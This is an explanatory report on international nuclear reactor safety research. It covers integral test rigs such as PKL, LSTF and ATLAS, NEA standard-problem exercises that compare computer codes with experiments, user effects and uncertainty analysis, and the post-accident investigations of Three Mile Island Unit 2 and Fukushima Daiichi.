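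The members then paid for a second project, which ran three more tests on the same problem. Even under unfavourable conditions, the water entering the vessel still contained at least 700 parts per million of boron, and circulation did not restart in several loops at the same time. PKL was well suited to this question because it had four complete loops at full height, and a rig that combines several loops into one cannot show whether they restart together.

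The NEA concluded that the problem was closed as far as experiments were concerned. That is reasonable for the movement of the water, but the 700 parts per million do not prove that a reactor would stay shut down. That depends on the fuel and on how well the water mixes inside the vessel, and an electrically heated core cannot test it. Some countries were still investigating boron dilution in 2012, and Spain's nuclear regulator, CSN, listed it again among the subjects of a PKL project it joined for 2021–2024.

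Other PKL tests covered reactors during maintenance, when the water fills the main pipes to only about three-quarters of their height. Plants around the world have lost their normal shutdown cooling several times in this state. In the rig, a standby steam generator could take over the cooling by condensing steam from the core in its tubes. This gives operators time, though the condensate is again free of boron. If the lid of the reactor vessel is already loose, steam eventually escapes into the containment.

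### Thermometers that respond too late

Pressurised-water reactors have thermometers just above the core. If the core dries out, the steam leaving it heats up past water's boiling point at that pressure, and the reading rises. Emergency procedures use this reading as a signal. In some plants, operators respond to a high reading by quickly letting steam out of the steam generators to lower the reactor's pressure, as in LOFT's test LP-SB-3.

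The first test of the ROSA project, Test 6-1, showed that the signal could come late. The test simulated a break at the top of the reactor vessel, where the nozzle for a control-rod drive had come out, and a failure of the high-pressure emergency pumps (Suzuki, Takeda and Nakamura, 2009). The break was one of two subjects the project had left for its members to define.

According to JAEA's *Reactor Instruments to Prevent PWR Severe Accident*, the thermometers detected overheated steam 70 seconds after the core began to overheat. At 2 °C a second, the cladding would heat up by 140 °C in that time. NEA's *Core Exit Temperature (CET) Effectiveness in Accident Management of Nuclear Power Reactor* (2010) reports that the operators had to stop the test early.

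Part of the reason is that the thermometers measure steam after it has left the hottest part of the core and passed cooler metal. JAEA compared two rod bundles and found quite different steam temperatures where a control-rod guide tube stood above the bundle. Water draining back into the vessel can also cool a thermometer while the rods below are dry.

The delay could be longer or shorter in a power station. LSTF has more metal per litre, so steam may cool more on its way to the thermometers than in a plant. But a real core is much wider, and its hottest spot can be further from the nearest thermometer. CSNI specialists took up the result in September 2007. They surveyed how member countries used these thermometers and looked for similar delays in tests at LOFT, PKL and the Russian rig PSB.

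For emergency procedures, the direction of the error matters more than the exact delay in seconds. If operators wait for a high reading, the core will already be hotter than the reading when they act. The procedure therefore needs a lower trigger temperature or a second signal, such as the water level in the vessel. Reactor designers had good reason to trust the thermometers, and only a test of the whole system, in which the reading triggered the operators' action, showed how long the delay could be.

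### Four pipes that should behave alike

In the ISP-50 test in ATLAS, KAERI opened a break half the size of one of the pipes that inject emergency water into the downcomer. It assumed that a diesel generator had failed and that the water meant for the broken pipe was lost, which left one emergency pump and three of the four tanks to supply water.

Steam from the core had to pass through the steam generators and the U-shaped pipes called loop seals to reach the break. Until the steam blows the water out of at least one loop seal, pressure builds up above the core and pushes the water level down. ATLAS has four loop seals. Two on the same side cleared after 190 seconds, and a third cleared after 1,236 seconds. The record does not list the fourth as clearing.

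The order in which the loop seals clear may depend on small differences in water level or flow resistance, so a single test cannot show which would clear first in a power station. A code that treats the four pipes as identical could calculate a reasonable average and still be wrong about each pipe.

### The same accident in two rigs

Researchers look for effects of size by running counterpart tests, which repeat the same accident in rigs of different scale. They first have to convert the conditions from one rig to the other. Choi and colleagues describe a test in ATLAS that repeated one in LSTF, with a small break equivalent to a six-inch pipe in the plant. ATLAS has about 0.52 times the height of LSTF and 0.39 times its flow area. By the rules above, events in ATLAS should take 0.72 times as long, and the power and flow should be 0.28 times as large.

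PKL and LSTF ran a counterpart test in PKL-2 and ROSA-2. It simulated a small break in a hot leg with no high-pressure emergency pumps, and the operators again let steam out of the steam generators. Both rigs are full height, so the timing needed no correction, but PKL could not reproduce the part of the accident above 45 bar.

If the converted results agree, size probably has little effect within the range tested, but that range is fairly narrow. LSTF has about three times the volume of PKL and five times that of ATLAS, while the plant has 48 times the volume of LSTF. The rigs also share some faults, such as high heat losses and electric heaters, so their results can agree with each other without matching the plant's.

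Disagreement is harder to interpret because it may be due to differences in size, pipe layout or starting pressure, or to a valve that opened at the wrong time. Analysts can try to separate these causes by calculating both tests with the same code and settings. If the code reproduces both results, it accounts for the difference, whatever its cause. If it reproduces only one, they know to look for a mistake in the other case.

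More rigs make the comparison stronger. In one series, PSB in Russia repeated a small-break accident that four other rigs, including LSTF, had already run. PSB had 1/300 of the volume of its plant, which extended the comparison to a smaller scale. It also modelled a Russian reactor design, so the comparison tested codes that Western engineers had developed for their own plants.

Bestion and colleagues find that the accuracy of system codes "may not depend upon the scale" of the experiment. This is more useful than agreement between two temperature curves, because if a code's errors do not grow between a very small rig and one several times larger, there is less reason to expect them to grow in the plant. Applying the finding to a plant is still an extrapolation, and they add that checking a code against all the available rigs does not guarantee that it will be right about everything in a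 power station. Many of them worked for organisations that run the rigs or develop the codes, which makes that warning more convincing.

### From host to host

No single rig has been used throughout the programme. The dates below come from the NEA's 2012 report, its *Advanced Thermal-hydraulic Test Loop for Accident Simulation (ATLAS) Project* and its *Experimental Thermal Hydraulics for Analysis, Research and Innovations in NUclear Safety (ETHARINUS)*.

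| Project | Main rig | Dates | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SETH, cooling-circuit part | PKL | April 2001 – June 2005 | 15 |
| PKL | PKL | January 2004 – May 2007 | 14 |
| ROSA | LSTF | April 2005 – March 2009 | 13 |
| PKL-2 | PKL | April 2008 – December 2011 | 14 |
| ROSA-2 | LSTF | April 2009 – October 2012 | 13 |
| ATLAS | ATLAS | April 2014 – March 2017 | 15 |
| ATLAS-2 | ATLAS | October 2017 – September 2020 | 10 |
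| ETHARINUS | PKL | October 2020 – September 2024 | 13 |
| ATLAS-3 | ATLAS | January 2021 – December 2024 | 10 |
| ATLAS-4 | ATLAS | January 2025 – December 2028 | 10 |

PKL-3 and PKL-4 ran between PKL-2 and ETHARINUS. Belgium, France, Germany, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and the United States took part in all ten projects in the table. The United Kingdom took part in the early projects but in none from 2014 onwards, while China and the United Arab Emirates joined with ATLAS. Japan hosted ROSA and joined the first ATLAS project but not the later ones.

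Members carried research questions from one project to the next. ROSA-2 studied medium-sized breaks and burst steam generator tubes, and ATLAS-2 and ETHARINUS later returned to both subjects. ATLAS-2 also studied the loss of shutdown cooling, as PKL had done. The first ATLAS project added tests of long power cuts after the Fukushima accident, in which the station lost the electricity for its pumps. Members of the PKL and ATLAS projects held joint workshops, most recently in Barcelona in November 2023, so that analysts could compare results from both rigs.

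ETHARINUS had 24 partners and a budget of €4.9 million. It tested how well a core cools when debris blocks part of it, and how operators should cool a reactor after several steam generator tubes burst. It also studied passive cooling systems, which rely on gravity and natural circulation instead of pumps. One of its last tests measured how stopping the main pumps after a small break affects peak cladding temperature, an effect LOFT had also investigated four decades earlier. Framatome dismantled PKL after the tests ended.

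PKL still contributes to the next project, SYSTHER, through 15 earlier experiments that Framatome proposed to share. LUT University and the CEA proposed 11 new tests in their own facilities. LUT University's *SYStem THERmal hydraulics (SYSTHER)* puts the budget at about €5 million, of which the university receives €1.2 million. The PKL data can be new to code developers who have not seen them, but nobody can change the conditions of tests that have already been run.

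ATLAS now has a model containment called CUBE. In the earlier ISP-50 test, water and steam from the break flowed into a tank with an open vent, so the tank stayed close to atmospheric pressure. In a real accident, the containment fills with steam, and its rising pressure affects how fast the reactor empties. Since ATLAS-3, KAERI has been able to test the circuit and the containment together.

ATLAS-4 has a budget of €4.6 million for ten tests. NEA's *ATLAS Phase 4 project launches to tackle challenging thermal-hydraulic safety issues* lists passive systems, natural circulation and further counterpart tests among the project's subjects. Passive systems make scaling harder. A pump can overcome a little extra friction or heat loss in a small rig, but a slight difference in density may be all that drives the water in a passive circuit, so the same losses can noticeably slow or stop the flow.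 According to NEA, the partners met in Brussels in April 2026 to discuss recent results and prepare new comparisons between codes and tests.

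## Testing computer codes by comparing predictions

Since 1973 the NEA's safety committee, the CSNI, has organised international standard problems (ISPs), exercises in which many teams calculate the results of the same experiment. A laboratory describes the experiment, the teams submit their calculations, and the laboratory compares these with the measurements and with each other. The NEA's *CSNI International Standard Problems (ISP)* (2000) lists 47 exercises from the first 25 years. They covered topics including broken pipes, hydrogen in containments and molten fuel on concrete, and four of the exercises used tests in LOFT.

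### How a standard problem works

ISP-1 used a straight pipe four metres long, filled with water at 240 °C and about 70 bar. Researchers broke a glass disc at one end, and the water flashed into steam. Six American institutions calculated the result with six codes, all of which assumed that steam and water stay in thermal equilibrium. The exercise showed that departures from equilibrium matter when the pressure falls this fast.

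ISP-3, in 1976, attracted 14 institutions from 14 countries and went badly. The rig had too few instruments, the teams were confused about the starting conditions, and their answers diverged so widely that they could not agree on any conclusions. The CSNI published its first rules for the exercises the following year. The fourth revision, the NEA's *CSNI International Standard Problem Procedures* (2004), sets out these steps:

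1. A country proposes an experiment, and the CSNI decides whether to adopt it.
2. Within six months, the host laboratory sends out drawings, starting conditions and a list of the quantities to calculate. It then holds a workshop to answer questions.
3. The teams have about six months to submit their results, along with the code version they used and the way they modelled the rig.
4. The host compares the results, and the teams meet to discuss the differences. They can also run further calculations to find the causes.
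5. Experts who preferably took no part review the final report, about two years after the CSNI approved the exercise.

In a blind exercise, teams calculate the test without seeing the measured results, while in an open exercise they can see the results first. The NEA recommends blind exercises where possible. The host of a blind exercise may still disclose the measured starting conditions, because operators cannot set a rig to exactly the planned values. Without these measurements, a team might get the wrong answer only because it had calculated a slightly different test.

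### Twenty-eight predictions of one accident

ISP-27 ran from June 1990 to July 1992 and used BETHSY, an electrically heated rig in Grenoble. BETHSY had the full height and a hundredth of the volume of a French 900-megawatt plant. The rig had three loops and 428 heater rods, and external heaters compensated for heat losses.

The test simulated a two-inch break in a cold leg, with no high-pressure emergency pumps available. The operators waited before letting steam out of the steam generators to lower the pressure, so the core became partly uncovered. The low-pressure pumps later refilled the circuit. The host offered 80 measured quantities for comparison, including pressures, flows, water levels and seven rod temperatures.

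Twenty-five institutions from 19 countries submitted 28 blind calculations using nine codes. The calculations reproduced all the important trends, and some matched the rig's overall behaviour well. But the teams had trouble calculating the flow through the break, although they knew the nozzle's characteristics. They also generally underestimated how well steam and water cooled the core as it boiled dry. RELAP5 had made a similar error in LOFT's small-break test LP-SB-3. This error is fairly safe because it makes the calculated fuel temperatures too high.

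After seeing the results, the teams submitted 20 more calculations, which were generally better. This is weak evidence of better codes, because the teams could now adjust their models to match those results.

A current exercise, ISP-53, uses both approaches. It concerns the COAL experiments in France, in which water floods bundles of hot, electrically heated rods. The teams first calculated two tests on undamaged rods with the results available, then two blind tests on rods shaped as if they had ballooned in an accident. The blind tests are demanding because a model adjusted to fit straight rods must be applied to a different shape. The NEA's *Progress in the ASNR COAL reflooding experiments* (2025) reports that nearly 40 experts from 10 countries met in Paris in June 2025 to present their blind predictions, and that the host revealed the measurements at the end of the meeting. The teams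 were then to recalculate the tests on ballooned rods with the measurements available.

### Same code, different answers

In ISP-27, users of the same version of RELAP5 got widely different results. D'Auria (1990), in *Outline of User effect on Codes Predictions*, named this problem the "user effect". The NEA's *Good Practices for User Effect Reduction* (1998) defines it as any difference between calculations that use the same code version and the same specifications.

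The user of a system code has to build the model of the plant by dividing the vessel and pipes into volumes, choosing among formulas and supplying values that nobody has measured exactly, such as the flow resistance of a pipe bend. Two competent engineers can make different choices, and each choice affects the rest of the calculation.

| User's task | How it can affect the result | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
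| Divide the rig into volumes | A few one-dimensional sections can represent a three-dimensional vessel in many ways | Guidelines for typical components |
| Choose formulas and flow resistances | Users can adjust them until the result looks right | Default values, with written reasons for any change |
| Set the time step | With some numerical methods, the answer depends on it | Repeat the calculation with other steps |
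| Establish the starting state | The model may still be drifting when the accident begins | Check that it is steady first |
| Enter the data | Typing and unit errors | Independent checking, software that finds inconsistencies |

In ISP-26, eighteen institutions calculated a small break in the Japanese test rig LSTF, with the experimental results already available. Their calculations were still not accurate enough, and users of the same code still got different results. The Japanese hosts then repeated the calculation with different settings to find the cause of the scatter among RELAP5 users. They traced much of it to the code's formula for friction between steam and water, combined with how users had divided the rig into volumes and represented the break. The user effect was therefore partly due to a fault in the code, because the choice of volumes matters less when the code models the physics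 correctly.

ISP-20 used a real accident, a burst steam generator tube at the Belgian power station Doel-2 in 1979. The organisers gave all participants the plant data in the same RELAP5 model, but participants modified it, and their results for the steam generators varied widely.

Experience seems to improve predictions. In two containment exercises, ISP-23 and ISP-29, the quality of the predictions was related to the teams' earlier work on similar problems. The 1998 report therefore recommends training, practice on known experiments, written records of every assumption, and checks by an independent expert. It also warns against tuning a model with unrealistic values, which can produce "the right answer for the wrong reasons".

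Standardising everything would reduce the scatter but could make the best answers worse. According to the report, experienced users sometimes make up for a known weakness in a code by building their own engineering knowledge into the model, and forcing them to use default values would prevent this. The rules for standard problems are a reasonable compromise, under which teams should follow the code's guidelines or explain why they did not.

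By 1998 the standard problems had shown that a newer generation of codes did not drastically reduce the user effect, although specialists had expected it to. According to the NEA's summary, measuring user effects was still a main purpose of the blind phase of ISP-50, more than a decade later, which dealt with a broken emergency-cooling pipe in ATLAS. Choi, Baek and colleagues report in *OECD International Standard Problem ISP-50 on the ATLAS DVI Line Break Test* that 11 organisations submitted 16 calculations using seven codes in the open phase.

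### Validation matrices

A code can do well in one standard problem by luck, or because its users have tuned it to one rig. The CSNI has therefore drawn up validation matrices, which are agreed lists of experiments for checking codes. Each matrix shows which tests included each of the physical processes that matter in an accident. Suitable tests for loop seal clearing, for example, include standard problems in three rigs of different sizes (LSTF, BETHSY and Italy's LOBI). The NEA keeps the data so that specialists who did not develop a code can check it.

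A matrix makes it harder for developers to present only the tests their code calculates well. It also exposes tuning, because a friction factor altered to fit one rig is likely to worsen the results for another. After changing the code, developers can repeat the whole set to check whether an improvement in one place has caused errors elsewhere. If the matrix lists no test for a process, researchers know what experiment to do next.

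These protections weaken as the data become familiar. The results are open to everyone, so developers can end up adjusting their formulas to the same tests they later use as evidence. Fell and Modro had wanted to keep these two uses separate. A matrix also covers only the processes its compilers know about. Most of its tests come from small rigs, so the organisers of ISP-20 wanted more data from real plants. But plant records can have unreliable times. Those in the Doel-2 records were uncertain by two minutes, and some were shifted by 20 minutes relative to others.

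Passing the tests in a matrix does not clear a code for every use. According to the 1998 report, users who apply a code to a new design or a different kind of accident should identify the most important processes, check the relevant formulas and show that the results still hold at the size of the plant.

### Reusing a 1996 test: the MUSA exercise

A single calculation doesn't show how much its result would change if the uncertain inputs were slightly different. MUSA, a European project that began in 2019 with 28 organisations from 16 countries, applied methods for estimating this to severe accidents. To prepare for calculations of whole plants, 17 partners practised on FPT1, the Phebus test of 1996. *Main outcomes of the Phebus FPT1 uncertainty and sensitivity analysis* (Mascari, Bersano and colleagues, 2023) describes the exercise.

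FPT1 suited this purpose because it was simpler than a plant accident and its data were well documented. Teams had already compared their codes with its measurements in ISP-46, so the MUSA partners did not aim to repeat the comparison. They could use the data to adjust their basic models before studying the uncertainties.

Each partner chose a set of uncertain inputs, such as the shape of aerosol particles or the temperature at which fuel melts, and gave each one a range and a probability distribution. A computer then drew random values for all of them at once, ran the accident code and repeated this many times.

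The partners used a formula by the statistician Samuel Wilks to decide how many runs they needed. Suppose an analyst wants an upper limit that covers at least 95% of possible results. Each run has a 95% chance of falling below the true 95% level, so the chance that all *n* runs do so is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% at *n* = 59. The analyst can therefore be 95% confident that the highest of 59 results is at or above that level. The number of runs needed does not depend on how many inputs vary, which makes the method attractive for complicated codes.

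Some runs crashed before the end of the simulated accident. If a code tends to fail in the harshest cases, the missing runs may be the ones that would have set the limit. Different partners did extra runs, replaced the failed ones, restarted them with shorter time steps, or changed an input in the third or fourth decimal place. A more cautious option is to assume that the failed runs would have given the highest results, and do enough runs to allow for that. Mascari and colleagues conclude that the field still needs a statistically sound way of handling failures.

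Computing time was another obstacle. A single calculation took from about ten minutes to eight hours, and a full analysis took from about an hour to almost 23 days. Analysing a power station would take longer. Most partners also had to write their own programs to connect the accident code to the statistical software.

The user effect appeared again, this time because partners chose different inputs and ranges. They also disagreed on what counted as an important input. The Italian agency ENEA classed a correlation of 0.25 between an input and a result as "moderate", while the University of Pisa classed it as "weak" and the Ukrainian company Energorisk as "little if any". These differences prevented any overall conclusion about how uncertain the calculated releases were.

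The results also show how easily readers could misinterpret an uncertainty range. In FPT1, 47.6% of the caesium released from the fuel stayed in the circuit, give or take 10.7 percentage points. In a table that appears to refer to this quantity, one partner's results ranged only from 46.4 to 47.0%. The range is this narrow because the inputs the partner varied had little influence. The code's prediction could be off by more than the range suggests, because the method leaves out errors in the code's equations and in any input that the analyst holds fixed.

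### When codes are wrong together

Errors that differ from team to team show up as scatter, and averaging many calculations reduces them. An error that all the teams share does neither. Close agreement can therefore coexist with a large mistake, as several exercises showed:

| Exercise | Experiment | Institutions | Common error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISP-22 | Steam generators lose their water supply | 17 | Failed to predict the flow in the reactor circuit after emergency water reached the steam generators |
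| ISP-24 | Molten steel and zirconium on concrete | 8 | Wrong trend in the melt's temperature |
| ISP-29 | Hydrogen in a containment | 10 | Too little separation into warm and cool layers |
| ISP-46 | Phebus FPT1 | 33 | No iodine gas during the fuel's breakup |

The error in ISP-29 could matter for safety, because a code that predicts too much mixing of the gases may miss a pocket with enough hydrogen to burn.

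Codes share errors because their developers read the same literature, fit formulas to the same small experiments and make similar simplifications. In MUSA, 11 of the 17 partners used the American code MELCOR. At least five of those began with a model of FPT1 from the NRC or Sandia National Laboratories, which develops the code. Sharing a model saves months of work and removes some of the user effect, but it also passes any mistake in the model to everyone who uses it. Measures to reduce scatter can therefore make calculations agree better without making them more accurate.

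Scatter among codes' predictions is best treated as a minimum estimate of their uncertainty. Using codes with separate origins and running blind tests under unfamiliar conditions both help, but only a measurement can reveal an error that all the codes share. According to the NEA's catalogue, participants often cannot tell which calculation is closest to reality when they have neither a measurement nor an exact mathematical solution to compare against. The teams that modelled the Fukushima accidents had this difficulty because much of the evidence was still inside the wrecked reactors.

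## Examining the damaged reactors at Three Mile Island and Fukushima Daiichi

Only a real accident lets researchers study how a full-size core of used fuel overheats inside a reactor vessel. The Phebus tests melted only small bundles of fuel rods, while at least 62 tonnes of the core melted in the second reactor at Three Mile Island (TMI-2). But many important quantities go unrecorded in an accident, and researchers cannot choose its conditions or repeat it with one thing changed. They have to work out what happened from damaged metal, incomplete records and calculations. NEA members shared this work after the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Fukushima Daiichi in 2011, but the two host countries gave their partners different kinds of access to the evidence.

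### A wrong picture of the core

The accident at TMI-2 began on 28 March 1979, when the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. A relief valve on the reactor's cooling circuit opened, as it should, but then failed to close. The circuit was losing water and filling with steam, but the operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank that controls the circuit's pressure, and concluded that the circuit was nearly full. They cut back the emergency water supply, and the core dried out.

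*Three Mile Island* (Rubin and Beckjord, 1994) describes how long it took to learn what happened in the accident. Within months of the accident, investigators had a sound account of the first 100 minutes, because instruments had recorded what the systems outside the containment were doing. They had to infer what had happened to the core. In October 1979, an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* described the damage to the fuel pellets as minimal, a common view at the time.

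About four years later, researchers knew that the upper part of the core was missing, leaving a hole of 9.3 cubic metres. By 1987 they had established that at least 45% of the core had melted and that about 19 tonnes had flowed to the bottom of the vessel. Rubin and Beckjord doubt that the early mistake delayed the discovery, since researchers spent most of the time inventing tools and removing wreckage in difficult conditions.

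The figure of 19 tonnes came from video inspections. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Progress Made in the Last Fifteen Years* (2005) gives 30 tonnes, but the vessel's investigators used the lower figure in their calculations.

### Cutting samples from the vessel

The US Department of Energy was already running a research programme on the damaged core. As the clean-up continued, workers found that molten material had burned a hole about 0.6 metres wide and 1.5 metres high through the steel plates around the core. Cameras also showed heat damage to instrument structures near the bottom of the vessel. The vessel had held, but nobody could tell how close it had come to failing.

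In October 1987 the NRC proposed an international project to find out. Eleven countries signed the agreement for the Vessel Investigation Project in June 1988: Belgium, Finland, France, West Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each had one seat on a management board, which approved the work and the budget, and one on a technical review group. The NRC was the operating agent. The project cost $9 million, about half of which was spent on removing samples from the vessel.

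The plant's owner, GPU Nuclear, gave the team 30 days. It provided access at its own expense, so the members paid only the extra cost of cutting and removing the samples, but they could not afford to stay longer. The technicians worked from a shielded platform about 12 metres above the bottom of the vessel and used electrical discharges to cut the steel under water. They were not allowed to pierce the vessel or seriously weaken it.

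They had practised on models and hoped for between 8 and 20 samples. Unexpected problems kept them from getting any in the first half of the period. In the second half they removed 15 pieces of vessel steel, along with 14 nozzles and two guide tubes, through which instruments had entered the core. The steel samples were prism-shaped and reached about halfway through the 13.7-centimetre-thick wall.

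### Steel as a thermometer

The vessel wall had no thermometers in it, but steel changes its internal structure when it gets hot enough. Metallurgists heated pieces of similar steel, left over from another reactor, to known temperatures for known times. They then compared these pieces with the samples from TMI-2 under the microscope and measured how hard both were.

The steel starts to change its crystal structure at 727 °C. At higher temperatures, small new grains appear next to the stainless-steel lining and later disappear as the surrounding grains grow. These and other signs gave a range of temperatures and times for each sample.

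Most of the samples stayed below 727 °C. In one oval area, about 1 metre by 0.8 metres, the inner surface of the steel reached 1,075 to 1,100 °C and may have stayed that hot for as long as 30 minutes. Less than half a centimetre into the wall, the steel was about 100 °C cooler, give or take 50 °C. The hot spot then cooled by 10 to 100 °C a minute.

The method cannot distinguish between temperatures below 727 °C, so the rest of the vessel could have been at any temperature from its normal operating level of about 327 °C up to 727 °C. This uncertainty matters because steel is much weaker at 700 °C than at 350 °C.

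Laboratories in eight of the member countries tested the steel. According to Rubin and Beckjord, the laboratories' independent examinations supported the estimated temperatures in the hot spot. One laboratory also found signs of overheating in a sample from elsewhere. Having several laboratories examine the steel was an advantage over an investigation by the host alone. However, they all studied pieces from the same few places and could not check what had happened between those places.

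The nozzles helped explain why the hot spot was so small. Some had melted well above the bottom of the vessel, with a solid crust around their lower parts. Small cracks in the vessel's lining contained silver, cadmium and indium from the control rods. Some debris had therefore reached the bottom before the main flow of molten fuel, and it seems to have shielded most of the steel. The hot spot probably formed where this layer was too thin.

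### Why the vessel held

The molten fuel reached the bottom of the reactor vessel 224 minutes after the reactor shut down. The 19 tonnes of debris were then still producing about 2.5 megawatts of heat. At 320 minutes the operators closed a valve, and the pressure in the vessel rose again. Hot steel under pressure slowly stretches, a process called creep, and can eventually tear.

The project's analysts calculated whether this should have happened. They ruled out failure by an instrument tube bursting or being pushed out of the vessel. They also found that the vessel could survive the hot spot as long as the steel around it stayed fairly cool. But samples of the debris suggested that it had cooled slowly, over many hours. When the analysts assumed this slow cooling, they calculated that the whole bottom of the vessel would overheat and fail within two hours of the melt's arrival.

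The real vessel was intact, and the steel samples indicated that it had cooled within those two hours. A rough calculation of the heat carried away by water also suggested that the debris had cooled before the pressure rose. Something had therefore removed heat faster than the calculations allowed.

The most likely explanation is that water ran into a narrow gap between the debris and the vessel, boiled there and escaped as steam through cracks in the debris. Further calculations showed that even small channels would have provided enough cooling. The clean-up workers had found that the debris hardly stuck to the steel, which fits with there being a gap. But nobody has direct evidence that water flowed there during the accident, and the accident codes of the time did not include this kind of cooling.

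The project aimed to measure the vessel's margin to failure but could not quantify it reliably. The NEA's 2012 report credits the project with showing that a vessel could fail at high temperature and pressure. Such a failure is physically plausible, but the evidence is weaker than the report's wording suggests, because the calculations that predicted it were wrong about the only vessel they could be checked against.

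The practical lessons depend less on the exact margin. Operators should keep trying to get water into a damaged reactor, even if it does not seem to work at first. At TMI-2, a crust kept the water away from the pool of molten fuel, which continued to grow for about 25 minutes after full emergency cooling resumed. Operators should also keep the pressure down. Lower pressure may make a violent reaction between molten fuel and water more likely, but Rubin and Beckjord report that most experts considered this the smaller danger.

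The failed prediction also led to new experiments. Sandia National Laboratories in the United States heated and pressurised models of the bottom of a reactor vessel in eight tests for the NRC. An NEA project extended the series between 1998 and 2002, with lower pressures and larger temperature differences across the wall. In these tests, researchers could set the temperature and pressure and watch the steel fail, which they could not do at TMI-2.

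Rubin and Beckjord both worked for the NRC, which had proposed and run the project, so their praise for it is unsurprising. But they are frank about the questions it left open, and its cost was modest, at nine million dollars, less than a tenth of the budget of the OECD LOFT Project.

### Pieces of the core for foreign laboratories

Before the vessel project began, the United States had arranged to send pieces of the core abroad. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Application for License to Export Nuclear Material and Equipment* (1987) describes plans to send a heavily shielded container by ship from Virginia to France, where workers would repack the samples for delivery to other European laboratories. Canada would receive a separate shipment.

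| Recipient | Planned maximum, grams | Contribution to European shipping |
|---|---|---|
| West Germany, two laboratories | 2,197 | $72,600 |
| United Kingdom | 1,092 | $48,400 |
| Canada | 1,014 | Separate shipment |
| European Commission laboratory, Karlsruhe | 845 | $12,100 |
| France | 585 | $60,500 |
| Switzerland | 520 | $12,100 |
| Sweden | 455 | $12,100 |
| **Total** | **6,708** | **$217,800** |

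The organisers based the contributions on each country's gross domestic product, not on how much material it wanted. Switzerland, for example, paid the minimum and was due to receive three samples, while France paid five times as much and was due to receive five. A country could ask for more than its contribution implied, as long as the pieces fitted into the container.

The material was free, but each recipient had to agree to dispose of its samples, including any that it never examined, and could not send them back. Responsibility passed to the recipient as soon as workers unloaded the container. A few hundred grams of extra waste was little burden for a laboratory that already handled used fuel, but a country without such a laboratory could hardly have taken part.

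The NEA later published the examination results in two volumes. Sending out the samples let foreign scientists measure the core themselves instead of relying on American measurements. The United States still had a strong influence on the programme, since it owned the samples and a Department of Energy official chaired the international group that organised the work.

### Calculating the accident

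The same group organised an exercise in which teams from several countries calculated the accident with their own computer codes. It resembled the NEA's standard problems, but was based on an accident at a power station instead of an experiment. According to *Summary of the Three Mile Island Unit 2 Analysis Exercise*, the purpose was to use the accident to test codes for severe accidents. Participants included research organisations from Italy, France, Britain and the Netherlands, and an American engineering company.

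In 2003, specialists from six organisations began a review of how far the codes had improved since then. The Nuclear Energy Agency published their findings, which follow the accident through four phases:

| Phase | Minutes after shutdown | First exercise | Codes in about 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water escapes with the main pumps running | 0–100 | Reasonable estimates of pressure and remaining water | Still good |
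| Pumps stop, core dries out and overheats | 100–174 | Answers diverged once the core began to heat up | Correct amount of hydrogen |
| A pump restarts and water reaches the core | 174–200 | No code predicted the large production of hydrogen | Better totals from some codes |
| Molten fuel collects and flows to the bottom | 200–300 | No code could model the main processes | Some could, but users doubted the results |

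The codes worked well for the part of the accident that resembled LOFT's small-break tests but became less reliable as the core lost its shape. In 2004, no code could predict that the vessel would hold the melt unless the user adjusted the code to give that result.

The improvement in the middle phases is probably real, because developers had also checked their new models against Phebus and other experiments. But the specialists were rating codes that they used or had developed, and everyone already knew how the accident had ended.

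A more basic problem was that the plant had not recorded the flow of water that operators added to the cooling circuit or drained from it. Each team therefore adjusted these flows until its code reproduced the measured pressure, so a good match with the pressure is weak evidence that the code is accurate. Two codes could also give different results for the core simply because their users had assumed different amounts of water.

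The specialists proposed to solve this by using an imaginary accident. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *Ability of Current Advanced Codes to Predict Core Degradation* (2009) describes the next exercise, in which all the teams calculated the same accident in a plant similar to TMI-2, under conditions set in advance. Any remaining differences between their results had to come from the codes or the people using them, but there was no longer a real result to compare the calculations with.

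### Three damaged reactors at Fukushima

In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the cores of Units 1, 2 and 3 melted. Researchers had less experimental evidence for these boiling-water reactors than for pressurized-water reactors like TMI-2. They also had to explain three accidents, each with a different sequence of failures.

High radiation kept people out of most of the reactor buildings. Investigators could establish the general course of events within a few years, but not where the fuel had gone or how fission products had escaped. NEA members have worked on these questions in a series of joint projects:

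| Project | Main work |
|---|---|
| BSAF | Calculating the accidents in the three reactors with different codes |
| ARC-F | Using information from the buildings, containments and water samples to refine the reconstruction |
| PreADES | Preparing to analyse fuel debris |
| TCOFF | Calculating the chemistry of the debris and fission products |
| FACE | Combining accident analysis, work on debris and data sharing, from July 2022 |

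BSAF began in 2012 with eight countries: France, Germany, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland and the United States. Canada, China and Finland joined for the second phase. The teams first calculated how the accident progressed in the six days after the earthquake. They later extended the calculations to about three weeks and added the release of radioactive material.

The teams modelling the Fukushima Daiichi accident did not know how much water had reached each core, the same difficulty that teams had faced with TMI-2. Fire engines had pumped water towards the reactors, but some of it had run off into other pipes. The more water a team assumed had reached a core, the less damage it calculated.

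The damage is best understood in Unit 1, which lost its cooling first. Most of its fuel appears to have melted and left the vessel. The plant's owner, TEPCO, scanned the reactor using muons, which are particles produced by cosmic rays and absorbed by dense material such as uranium. The scan found little fuel where the core had been.

Units 2 and 3 kept some cooling for more than a day, and their final state is harder to calculate. In Unit 2, the muon scan showed a large mass of dense material still in the bottom of the vessel, and a camera below the vessel found debris that had leaked out. A robot also found debris beneath the Unit 3 vessel. These inspections showed that both vessels had leaked, but not how much fuel had escaped, when it escaped or what it was made of at that point.

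The teams also had trouble working out what had happened to the radioactive material outside the plant. In ARC-F, calculations of how it spread gave different results with different sets of weather data, according to the Nuclear Energy Agency (2021). An error in the wind data can look like an error in the source term, so measurements on the ground are only an indirect check on the accident codes.

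### New evidence after ten years

As radiation levels fell and access improved, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) began a second round of investigations in September 2019. Toyoshi Fuketa, an adviser to the regulator, summarised them in a presentation in the Nuclear Energy Agency's *NEA Nuclear Safety Research Joint Projects Week* (2023). Investigators had found heavy caesium contamination in the shield plugs, the thick concrete covers above the reactors, and in the pipes for venting the containments. They were using these deposits to work out where radioactive material had leaked. They had also studied video of the explosions for signs that other flammable gases had burned along with the hydrogen. In addition, they had examined damage to the concrete below the reactor vessel.

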